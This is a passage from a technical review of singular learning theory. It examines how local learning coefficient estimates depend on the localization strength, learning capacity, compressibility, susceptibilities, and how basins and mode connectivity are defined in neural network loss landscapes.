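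Vaintrob makes the stronger claim that the singular prediction gets even the power law of the free energy wrong, but leaves out much of the mathematics. The model also freezes every other layer and treats the loss as the error in approximating W. A real network's loss may be insensitive to many of the small singular values, which could create the missing gap. Vaintrob acknowledges that this kind of factorization may be a poor model of learning in general. The case therefore rules out only one natural way of building a degenerate model of a weight matrix.

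### Counting at finite resolution

Ege Erdil (2023) raised related doubts in *My impression of singular learning theory*. Erdil starts from weights that can take only finitely many values, as in a computer. The complexity of a function is then the negative logarithm of the share of weight settings that produce it. Erdil argues that this count already explains why training favours simple functions, and is unsure what more one learns by making the resolution infinitely fine and the dataset infinitely large while the model stays the same size.

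Erdil also distrusts the assumption that the loss is analytic. The values of an analytic function in one small region determine it everywhere, and the usual approximation theorems guarantee that an approximation is close to a function's values, but not that it behaves the same way near a singularity. Finally, if generalization depended on smoothness at tiny scales, networks should have got worse as people stored weights with fewer digits, and Erdil sees no sign of that.

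One answer in the discussion is that the volume definition of λ is essentially the same as a count of stored settings, but does not depend on details of the number format. The definition requires only calculus, and the difficult algebra is needed only to compute exact values.

Another commenter gives an example in which the theory gives more information than the count. A network multiplies its input by θ₁θ₂, and the correct output is zero, so the loss is θ₁²θ₂². Every point on either axis gives the same function, so a complexity measure defined on functions cannot distinguish these points. Singular learning theory predicts that the posterior concentrates at the origin, where the axes cross. Erdil replies that a grid of finite resolution also favours the origin, because many nearby settings round to the zero function, and asks why anyone needs to know which of several equivalent settings is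 more likely.

The low-loss area concentrates near the origin as ε shrinks, but very slowly. The exponent is ½ everywhere on the axes, and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the inner square where both lie between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 1% of the total area. This square contains 42% of the low-loss area at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². Its share reaches 99% only at about ε = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is smaller than any positive number in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

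Erdil's point about precision is a much bigger problem for the limit than for measurements at finite scales. Rounding has little effect on V(ε) when ε is well above the change in loss that the rounding causes. Erdil accepts that a grid at one resolution misses what happens as the scale changes, which λ(ε) describes.

### Symmetries that survive

Some degeneracy is exact in any trained network. If the correct output of the two-weight network changes from 1 to 1.001 times its input, the minima still form a curve, ab = 1.001, and λ is still ½. Vaintrob accepts that such symmetries survive but considers their effect small compared with the measured effect. This is plausible for an attention head. A head that maps signals of 512 numbers to queries and keys of 64 numbers has 65,536 weights in its query and key matrices. Their exact symmetry accounts for 64² = 4,096 directions, about 6% of the total.

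The best agreement between exact and estimated values comes from models that are degenerate by construction, such as the deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used to test their estimator. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) extend exact formulas to networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For modular addition, each of the K hidden units has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α² changes nothing, so one direction per unit is redundant. If no other direction is redundant, then

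λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

This is slightly less than 3pK/2, half the number of weights. For p = 53 the difference is 0.6%. The formula therefore fits Vaintrob's view that exact symmetries make only a small correction.

When Cullen and colleagues varied p and K, the estimated LLC grew linearly with each, as the formula predicts. But half the number of weights also grows linearly with each, so this test can't distinguish the formula's prediction from half the weight count. They ran the estimator with nβ = 30 and interpret absolute LLC values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

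A further difficulty is that the formula's assumptions fail for the standard network in these experiments, which has p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formula assumes that the loss curves upwards along all 161,792 directions it counts. But modular addition has only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, with 53 outputs each, so there are 148,877 numbers to fit. At a perfect fit, the squared error can curve upwards in at most that many directions.

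The formulas also rank the two kinds of solution in the opposite order to the estimates. With the first layer frozen, the formula for a memorizing solution gives at most pK/2, or 27,136 for this network. The formula for the generalizing solution gives 80,896, yet the estimated LLC falls as the network generalizes. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct units, but this network would have to use fewer than about 344 to bring the generalizing value below 27,136.

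Even so, the estimates followed the change in the network's behaviour. Cullen and colleagues computed the estimated LLC from the training data alone, but its average over 100 random seeds rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved. After accuracy levelled off, the trace of the Hessian began to rise while the estimated LLC kept falling. Comparisons within one training run can therefore be informative even when nobody knows how the estimate relates to the limiting exponent.

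Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery had earlier measured the LLC in a different kind of network trained on modular addition. For networks that generalized, the estimate was close to 8p, twice the 4p expected for the simplest circuit. For networks that learned a random table, which can only be memorized, it grew roughly as p². The estimate rose slightly with network size, but much less than proportionally, unlike in the quadratic networks. Vaintrob now classes these results as thermodynamic measurements that do not depend on the singular limit.

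### Learning capacity

In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) define a quantity that has a value at every finite n. They treat the number of examples as the inverse temperature and define the learning capacity as

C(n) = −n² · dU/dn,

where U(n) is the average loss on a new example after Bayesian learning from n examples. If U(n) is a constant plus λ/n, then C(n) = λ. For large n the capacity is therefore half the number of weights in an ordinary model, and λ in a degenerate one. With less data it can be lower, because the examples don't yet constrain some of the weights.

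Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated this quantity for trained networks in *Learning Capacity*. They trained 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes, using different data subsets and random seeds. They then fitted a curve to the average loss on held-out examples and computed C(n) from the curve's slope. The digit task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The table gives results for 50,000 examples, and its last column shows the capacity divided by the number of examples.

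| Network and data | Weights | Capacity | Test loss | Capacity ÷ examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| LeNet, digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 | 0.091 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 | 0.116 |

The capacities are below 2% of the number of weights. For many of the networks, the capacity levelled off at both small and large n. Chen and colleagues take the value at large n to be λ, but the evidence is limited. Their main fit uses a sigmoid curve, which levels off by construction, although they report similar estimates from a polynomial. The capacity of the all-convolutional network had not levelled off at the largest n.

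The last column gives another reason for caution. If the wide ResNet had reached the limiting regime, more data could lower its loss by at most 0.116. That would leave a loss of about 0.31 that no amount of data could remove, which seems high for photographs with clear labels.

Learning capacity depends only on predictions, so it is the same in any coordinates, and Chen and colleagues could compute it for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers as well. But it is not local. It describes an architecture, a training procedure and a dataset, averaged over many networks, so it cannot be assigned to one checkpoint. It is also a modest guide to which architecture does best, with an average rank correlation with test loss of 0.40 on digits, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on the WikiText-2 language data.

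### Compression at a stated tolerance

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates the LLC to the number of bits needed to send data using a model. The sender first transmits a probability distribution that the model can represent, then the data encoded with that distribution. As in Lau and colleagues' count of bits, specifying the distribution takes more bits when V(ε) is smaller. A smaller tolerance ε lengthens this description but shortens the encoded data, and the total is shortest when ε is proportional to 1/n. The excess length over a code based on the true distribution has the same λ log n and log log n terms as the free energy, plus a term that stays bounded.

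The theorem requires the model to contain the true distribution exactly and to stay the same size as n grows, so Vaintrob's objections apply to it. When a model has many weights, the bounded term can also be as large as the leading term. For example, in a bowl with a million weights, each with curvature 10⁻⁶, the leading term is 5.5 million at n = 60,000. The bounded term includes half the sum of the log curvatures, which is −6.9 million.

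The experiments don't depend on the limit. Urdshals and colleagues compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They used methods such as quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and factorizing the weight matrices, and measured how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally less compressible. For quantization, the relationship was linear over much of training. Urdshals and colleagues treat this as an independent check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

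The check compares two finite-scale quantities, so it supports the estimates without showing that they are close to the limiting exponent. The volume argument also doesn't guarantee a linear relationship. The number of bits needed to reach a tolerance ε is the area under the curve of λ(ε) against log ε, from the largest tolerance down to ε. An LLC estimate is roughly the height of that curve at one tolerance. Two models can have the same height at that tolerance but different areas, so the relationship found in Pythia would have to be tested separately in other model families.

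## How much does the answer depend on the localization strength?

An estimate of the LLC depends on the localization strength γ as well as the inverse temperature β. Researchers usually choose γ by trial and error, but adjusting it can change the estimate for a single trained network by orders of magnitude.

### From a ball to a penalty

The definition of the LLC uses a ball around w* and ignores everything outside it. Because it is hard to sample inside a ball with a sharp edge, Lau and colleagues replaced the ball with a quadratic penalty. This gives the local posterior

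p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

and their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) ),

where E is the average over the local posterior and β is 1/log n. Urdshals and colleagues use the same two formulas for the Pythia language models. In a direction where the loss is constant, only the penalty limits the weights, and they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√γ.

For a quadratic loss the estimate has an exact formula. Let xᵢ be the displacement from w* along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian and hᵢ the curvature there, so that the excess loss is ½Σhᵢxᵢ². The exponent of the local posterior is then −½Σ(nβhᵢ + γ)xᵢ² plus a constant, which means that each xᵢ is an independent normal variable with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). Direction i therefore adds ½hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) to the average excess loss. Multiplying by nβ and summing gives

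λ̂ = Σ ½ · nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

Every direction with positive curvature contributes ½ to the exact LLC, however small the curvature. Its contribution to the estimate is nearly ½ when nβhᵢ is much larger than γ, exactly ¼ when the two are equal, and almost zero when nβhᵢ is much smaller.

Take three weights with curvatures 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, so that the exact LLC is 1.5. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400. A perfect sampler would return these values:

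| γ | From h = 1 | From h = 10⁻³ | From h = 10⁻⁶ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Trying a nearby value of γ is a weak check, because the estimate can be steady and still be far from the exact value. Doubling γ from 1 to 2 lowers the estimate only from 1.03 to 1.00, although the exact value is 1.5. The estimate changes little because none of the three curvatures is close to γ/(nβ), the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount.

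In the quadratic formula, n, β and γ matter only through the ratio nβ/γ, so raising γ tenfold has the same effect as cutting nβ tenfold. When the penalty is very weak, the estimate approaches half the number of non-zero eigenvalues. When it is very strong, γ dominates every denominator and

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ) · tr(H).

A strongly localized LLC estimate is the trace of the Hessian times a constant. It therefore measures raw sharpness and depends on parameter rescaling just as sharpness does, a dependence the LLC was supposed to avoid.

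### One function, two estimates

The effect of rescaling is visible in the two-weight network at moderate values of γ too. The exact LLC is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where the non-zero curvatures are 2 and 100.01. With nβ = γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives

½ · 200/(200 + 100) ≈ 0.33 at (1, 1), and

½ · 10,001/(10,001 + 100) ≈ 0.495 at (10, 0.1).

The two settings compute the same function, but the second looks about 50% more complex. The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the code stored ln a and ln b and penalized squared distance in those coordinates, the estimate would be 0.33 at both points.

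This doesn't contradict the proof that λ is invariant, because the proof applies only in the limit. If γ stays at 100 and nβ rises to 10,000, the two estimates become 0.498 and 0.500. Lau and colleagues report an experiment that verified invariance under rescaling. The formula predicts that such a test will succeed whenever nβh is far larger than γ in every direction that matters, and that it will fail in directions where nβh and γ are similar.

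### Too weak or too strong

Making γ small weakens the penalty and causes a different error, because a Gaussian penalty only makes distant points less likely, whereas a ball excludes them. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the loss term in the exponent grows but the penalty does not, so the distribution can eventually move to a better minimum far from w*.

Suppose another minimum lies at distance D from w* and has a loss lower by Δ. Ignoring the volumes of the two low-loss regions, the local posterior puts more mass near the other minimum than near w* once nβΔ exceeds γD²/2. For Δ = 0.001, D = 1 and the same million examples, γ must be above about 145 to keep the posterior near w*. But at γ = 145, the estimate for the three-curvature example is 0.67 instead of 1.5. If γ is lower and the posterior moves to the other minimum, the average loss falls below the loss at w* and the estimate is around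 −70.

More data doesn't help in this case. The localization strength γ must exceed 2nβΔ/D² to hold the distribution in place, and it must be far below nβh to include a direction of curvature h. Both limits are proportional to nβ, so a suitable γ exists only if h is much larger than 2Δ/D². Here 2Δ/D² is 0.002, which is larger than two of the three curvatures.

If the other minimum has exactly the same loss but is more degenerate, its advantage in volume grows only as a power of nβ. A γ that grows somewhat faster than log n is then enough to keep the distribution near w*. But with any fixed γ, however large, the estimate at (0, b) for the loss x²y⁴ would tend to ¼ rather than ½ as n grows.

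Degenerate directions put a tighter upper limit on γ. For the loss w⁴, the typical displacement under the loss term alone is about (nβ)^(−1/4), and the penalty at that distance is negligible only if γ is well below √(nβ), which is about 270 for nβ = 72,400. At that nβ, a perfect sampler would return 0.25 for γ = 1, 0.22 for γ = 100 and 0.08 for γ = 1,000, while the correct value is ¼. For losses that grow as higher powers of the distance, γ has to be smaller still. The largest safe γ therefore depends on the degeneracy that the estimator is meant to measure.

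### The missing condition on γ

Lau and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix. They replace the free energy of a ball around w* with that of the penalized distribution, then extend an existing proof to show that the quantity they sample matches the penalized free energy in its two leading terms, nLₙ(w*) and λ̃ log n. They don't prove that the coefficient λ̃ equals the LLC. They conjecture that it does "given certain conditions on γ" and leave those conditions to future work. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still set γ by hand or put an explicit boundary around the region instead.

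The general theory implies that fixing γ is not enough to make λ̃ local to w*. A Gaussian penalty, like any positive prior, leaves exponents unchanged. Under the usual conditions, λ̃ at any fixed γ is therefore the learning coefficient of the whole parameter space, which is the smallest exponent among all the best minima. This coefficient is the same for every w*, and it equals the LLC at w* only if w* is one of the most degenerate of the best minima.

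Lau and colleagues' main comparison with exact values can't settle the conjecture, although they say that all their experiments support it. For deep linear networks, they compared estimates with Aoyagi's formula, which gives the coefficient of the whole parameter space. They chose a global minimum at random for each network and note that they aren't certain its LLC equals that coefficient, although they expect the difference to be small. We would therefore see close agreement whether the estimator returns the local coefficient or the global one.

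The penalty was also very weak in those experiments, which used γ = 1 with up to a million examples and inputs between −10 and 10 (mean square about 33). Inputs of that size make the loss steep, so nβh was probably far above γ in most of the directions that matter. The good agreement doesn't carry over to a network with many shallow directions or to an experiment with a much lower nβ.

### How researchers choose γ

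Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, and they used γ = 1 for the deep linear networks and ResNet-18. If the sampler drifts to lower losses and returns a negative estimate, a larger γ can help. But if γ is too large, it can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, and the samples then no longer reflect the local geometry.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned its settings for numerical stability and used γ = 5 in one experiment and γ = 1 in three others. Tuning for stability is a reasonable way to obtain a finite number, but it doesn't show that the number is close to the LLC.

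Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, estimated the LLC of a network with 20,601 weights that solves a heat equation. The estimate depends on γ and an assumed noise level σ. With both set to 1, it was always about 9.5 across batch sizes, learning rates and random seeds. Reducing σ to 0.1 raised the estimate only slightly, but σ = 0.01 often gave negative values, so Barajas-Solano rejected that setting.

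The test with σ also indirectly tests γ, because dividing σ by 10 multiplies the loss by 100, which has the same effect in the quadratic formula as dividing γ by 100. The estimate changed little, which is encouraging because it suggests that few directions have curvatures in the range that the smaller σ brought in. But a steady estimate can still leave out shallower directions, as the three-curvature example shows. Barajas-Solano says it is not obvious whether σ = 1 makes the estimate too high or too low.

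In their work on grokking, Cullen and colleagues varied only γ and the sampler's step size on one trained network. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude and, at each step size, varied log-linearly with γ. They warn that γ stabilizes the sampler but "changes the target", and prefer to raise nβ before adding any penalty.

Raising nβ strengthens the loss term but can't entirely replace γ. In the two-weight network, the low-loss strip has infinite area, so the local posterior can't be normalized when γ = 0. Cullen and colleagues suggest a weak prior that matches the weight decay used in training, which makes the posterior normalizable but doesn't hold the weights near w*. They also recommend estimating at several temperatures and extrapolating against 1/log(nβ), which corrects for the multiplicity m. The extrapolation doesn't remove the error from γ, because that error has a different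 form, ½γ/(nβh + γ) in a direction of curvature h.

The settings in use differ by much more than you would expect from their values of γ. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) sampled around a small language model with γ = 300 and nβ = 30. The table compares this with other published settings and gives, for each, the contribution of a direction with curvature 1, which would be ½ in the exact LLC. The Pythia-1B row uses the reference settings of a standard software library.

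| Network | γ | nβ | γ/(nβ) | Contribution when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, a million examples | 1 | 72,400 | 0.00001 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4,600 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Heat equation | 1 | 46 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1B on brackets | 100 | 636 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Modular addition | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Two-layer language model | 300 | 30 | 10 | 0.05 |

Curvatures in different networks aren't directly comparable, partly because they depend on how the loss is averaged. But if applied to the same network, the first setting would come close to counting curved directions, while the last would mostly add up their curvatures.

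Cullen et al. and Lau et al. both keep the sampler's settings fixed when they compare models. Fixed settings are necessary for a meaningful ranking but don't guarantee one. Suppose network A has two directions of curvature 1 and network B has ten of curvature 10⁻³, with nβ = 72,400. At γ = 1, the estimates are 1.0 for A and 4.9 for B. At γ = 10,000, they are 0.88 and 0.04, so the order reverses. A ranking is convincing only if it stays the same when γ changes by several orders of magnitude, or if the purpose of the comparison determines γ.

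### The choice in a billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, faced the same dilemma in the language model Pythia-1B. They studied how it matches brackets, usually varying one attention head or one MLP at a time. They wanted samples whose predictions stay close to the original model's, so they defined a region U in which the average KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changes by at most 0.02, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size.

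With the library's reference settings, including γ = 100, none of their 48 sampling chains ended inside U. At the smaller of the two step sizes, weights moved by about three times their typical size, and the estimate was negative in nearly all conditions. They calculate that holding the displacement to 0.05 of the typical size would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the gradient of the loss is negligible compared with that of the penalty, so the chain samples the penalty alone. By the formula for a quadratic loss with nβ = 636, a direction would need a curvature above about 1,100 to contribute more than ¼ to the estimate.

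Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to U directly instead of tuning γ. They drew weights from a Gaussian, discarded the draws outside U, and reweighted the rest by their loss. They also measured loss as the divergence from the model's own predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum and leaves no lower minimum for the distribution to move to. Measuring displacements relative to each weight matrix's typical size reduces the dependence on layer rescaling, and would remove it in the two-weight network. The limits of U must still be chosen, but a limit on how much the model's behaviour may change is easier to justify than a value of γ.

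The reweighted estimates that passed their reliability checks were within about 1% of a constant times the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the Hessian of this loss. In a separate run with another sampler, ranking the model's 144 components by LLC estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by Fisher trace (rank correlation 0.997). At these settings, the LLC estimate adds little information to a measurement of average curvature.

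To find out how a weaker penalty changes the estimate, Ji and colleagues computed the spectrum of the Fisher matrix for each component and put it into the quadratic formula. As nβ/γ rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the estimate grew about fifteenfold, roughly as the 0.6 power of the ratio. It didn't level off, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between large and small, so no value of γ separates the directions that should count from those that shouldn't.

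The choice of localization strength also changed a scientific conclusion. Ji and colleagues had identified 26 components that carry out the bracket matching, by switching off parts of the model and observing the effect. They then tested whether each component's local geometry changes during training at the same time as its effect on predictions. For these 26 components, the correlation was 0.56 when they measured geometry with the trace, which corresponds to a strong penalty, but only 0.09 when they used the estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁶. For the other 118 components, the two correlations were similar, at 0.49 and 0.47. They explain the difference by proposing that a bracket-matching component grows stronger along directions that already have high curvature, which raises the sum of the curvatures but not the number of curved directions.

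### Susceptibilities, influence functions and the loss kernel

Several other measurements also depend on γ because they use the same local posterior. Each is a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together as the weights are sampled. In the table, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, L is the average loss, and φ is any quantity computed from the weights.

| Measurement | Formula | What it describes |
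|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ − L) | How the average of φ responds when the data shift towards example i |
| Bayesian influence function | −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ) | How the average of φ responds when training example i gets more weight |
| Loss kernel | Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) | Whether the same changes in the weights affect examples i and j |

The first formula comes from differentiating the average of φ. If a data shift of size s changes the loss from L to L + sΔL, the derivative at s = 0 is −nβ·Cov(φ, ΔL). Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as this derivative divided by nβ. Their φ is the rise in loss when only one component's weights move, so its average, multiplied by nβ, is an LLC estimate for that component. *Patterning in Practice* defines susceptibilities with the population loss but estimates them with the training loss, so the two use different distributions.

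For a quadratic loss, γ determines which directions dominate a susceptibility. Let φ be the rise in the whole network's loss, and suppose that the data shift adds curvature kᵢ in direction i. Then

χ = −½ Σ hᵢkᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)².

For a given kᵢ, the term is largest when the curvature hᵢ equals γ/(nβ), which is 10 with the settings of Baker and colleagues. A different γ would give more weight to directions with a different curvature, and wouldn't simply rescale all the results.

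The other two covariances have a similar form. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, then to leading order

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) ≈ gᵢᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ gⱼ.

Like the damping added to the Fisher matrix, the term γI makes the answer depend on Euclidean distance between weights. In the two-weight network with noisy labels and nβ = γ = 100, the covariance between two examples is about 1.5 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), even though the two weight settings make identical predictions.

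These covariances can be more sensitive to γ than the LLC estimate is. In the quadratic formula, each direction adds at most ½ to the estimate. But if the training loss is flat along some direction while the losses on two test examples slope along it, that direction's contribution to their covariance is proportional to 1/γ and grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Dividing by the standard deviations would remove the overall scale, but such directions would still dominate the result when γ is small.

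Baker and colleagues ran several checks on their susceptibilities, but none of the checks they list varies the localization strength γ. The values varied substantially across attention heads and datasets, and had little correlation with the change in loss after switching off a head. Averages of the token-by-token values agreed well with susceptibilities measured for whole datasets, with a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.8, against a theoretical value of 10. These results show that the measurements are consistent with one another and contain information that simpler measures miss. Baker and colleagues also point out that the size of a data shift is arbitrary, so comparisons of magnitude between different shifts mean little.

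*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises another objection, about repeatability. It perturbs the optimizer and observes what happens as training continues. It notes that susceptibilities are instead averages estimated by sampling, so there is no independent continuation of training whose variability could be compared with the differences between checkpoints.

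*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which groups tokens by their susceptibilities, comes closest to testing γ. For Pythia-14M, it replaced the local posterior with a Gaussian of equal width in every direction, the limit of a very strong penalty, so that the loss no longer affected which weights were sampled. The share of variance explained by the largest principal component rose from 71% to 87%, and the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288. The paper concludes that the two kinds of susceptibility are meaningfully different and that the Gaussian version is in many ways inferior. The loss therefore had a real effect on the original samples. But the comparison covers only one extreme, so it doesn't show how many of the 510 clusters would remain after a tenfold change in γ.

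## Where does a basin end when minima are connected?

Researchers impose both the localization strength γ and the radius of a ball on the landscape. Defining a basin as the low-loss region that contains the trained network would be more natural, because the loss itself would set the boundary, but in the two-weight network that region is unbounded.

### Infinite valleys

The loss ½(ab − 1)² is at most a tolerance ε when ab is within √(2ε) of 1. If ε is below ½, ab must be positive, so the weights are either both positive or both negative, and the low-loss set has two separate parts. The loss is exactly ½ on both axes, so when ε is ½ or more, the set includes the axes and the two parts merge at the origin. The number of basins therefore depends on the tolerance. The area of the set, as before, is infinite at every positive tolerance.

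Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region with similar error. Dinh and colleagues interpreted the size of this region as the volume of the largest connected set that contains the minimum and has loss less than ε above it. They proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every ε at every minimum where neither weight matrix is zero.

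The proof makes rescaled copies of a small box. In the two-weight network, the square where both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1 has an area of 0.04 and a loss of at most 0.022. Multiplying a by 2.44 and dividing b by 2.44 turns the square into a rectangle with the same area and the same losses, which doesn't overlap the square. Repeating the step gives infinitely many non-overlapping rectangles. Increasing the factor gradually from 1 to 2.44 connects each one to the next through points of equally low loss. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, rescaling by α multiplies the volume of a box by α^(n₁−n₂), so when the layers differ in size, a single copy can be as large as we like.

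By this measure all minima are equally flat, so it can't be used to compare them.

### Paths between trained networks

Rescaling connects different copies of one network. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found that low-loss paths also connect independently trained networks, a property known as mode connectivity. These paths are generally curved. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses that the loss is often very high at the midpoint of the straight line between two such networks.

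The usual measure of this is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines, following Frankle and colleagues, as

max L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)), with t between 0 and 1.

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. Measuring the barrier from the mean of the two networks' losses assumes that those losses are about the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead measures it from a straight line drawn between the two losses. If the loss rises steadily from 2 to 3 along the path between the networks, the barrier is 0.5 by the first definition and 0 by the second.

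A high barrier on the straight line between two minima doesn't show that they are in different valleys. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are on the same zero-loss curve, but the straight line between them passes through (5.5, 0.55), where the loss is 2.05. The straight line between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has a barrier of only ½, yet no low-loss path connects them, because every path crosses ab = 0, where the loss is ½.

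Adding a second hidden unit removes this separation. The network then multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) both equal (cos t, sin t), this sum is always 1, so increasing t from 0 to 180 degrees moves both vectors from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) while the loss stays at zero. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) gives the general rule for linear networks. Let r be the smallest layer width, counting the input and output, and let b be the number of hidden layers with that width. If the correct matrix has rank r, the set of exact solutions has 2^b separate parts. If its rank is lower, the set is connected. The two-weight network has r = 1 and b = 1, so its solutions form two parts. The solutions of narrow non-linear networks can also form separate parts, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a case in which different optimizers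 provably end up in different parts.

Some barriers exist only because two networks number their hidden units differently. In the network with two hidden units, one solution may use only the first unit and another only the second. They compute the same function, but the barrier between them is ⅛. Renumbering the units of one network makes the two identical. According to *BUMP*, Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) found no barrier between independently trained networks after suitably renumbering their units. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in networks that divide their work among several expert subnetworks, again after matching the parts. Networks that share the early part of their training are often linearly connected without any matching.

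### Barriers in transformers

Permutations are not enough for transformers, which have many more symmetries. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) also use rotations of the signal passed between layers and the invertible matrices inside each attention head. Applying these symmetries doesn't change what a model computes. They start from the alignment that makes the two models' weights most similar, then adjust the continuous symmetries of both models by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line between them.

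The models tested were publicly available and had been trained independently. The table gives the loss barriers for vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet and for Pythia language models on WikiText.

| Model | No alignment | Matching the weights | Adjusting one model | Adjusting both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
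| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Without alignment, the worst vision model on the line is about as bad as guessing at random among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives a loss of 6.9. Matching the weights hardly helps, and for the two largest Pythia models it raises the barrier. Adjusting the symmetries removes most of the barrier. A barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 1.2. For ViT-Large, accuracy stays above 69% along the whole line. The barrier also stays low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but is much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization matter as well as scale.

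These numbers are upper limits on the barrier that would remain under the best alignment. Li and Shen prove that any alignment reached by adjusting both models can also be reached by adjusting only one, so the drop from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia 160M comes entirely from a better search. A still better search might lower the barrier further, so a large remaining barrier, like OLMo's, doesn't prove that a low one is impossible.

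Whether two checkpoints share a basin therefore depends on whether the path has to be straight, which symmetric copies we compare, and how much we let the loss rise along the path. The two aligned Pythia 160M models are in the same basin if we tolerate a rise of 0.2 nats, but no one has shown that they are if we tolerate only 0.01.

### One connected set, several learning coefficients

Even if we accept the connected set as the basin, the LLC can vary within it, as it does for the loss x²y⁴ discussed earlier. In deep linear networks, the values can differ greatly.

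Consider a network that multiplies its input by a 2×2 matrix A and then by a 2×2 matrix B, and suppose that the correct output is always zero. The solutions are the pairs with BA = 0. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) describe three sheets that make up this set:

- A is zero and B is arbitrary.
- B is zero and A is arbitrary.
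- Neither matrix is invertible, and BA = 0.

The codimension of a sheet is the number of independent directions that lead away from it. It is 4 for each of the first two sheets and 3 for the last. For linear networks whose layers all have the same width, Hitchcock and Hoogland state that the LLC at a point is half the smallest codimension among the sheets that pass through it. Here are three solutions that all compute the zero function:

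| A | B | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Identity | 2 |
| Diagonal, entries 0 and 1 | Diagonal, entries 1 and 0 | 3/2 |
| Zero | Zero | 3/2 |

The first value follows from B being invertible near that solution, which makes BA small exactly when A is small. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squares of A's four entries, which has exponent 4/2 = 2.

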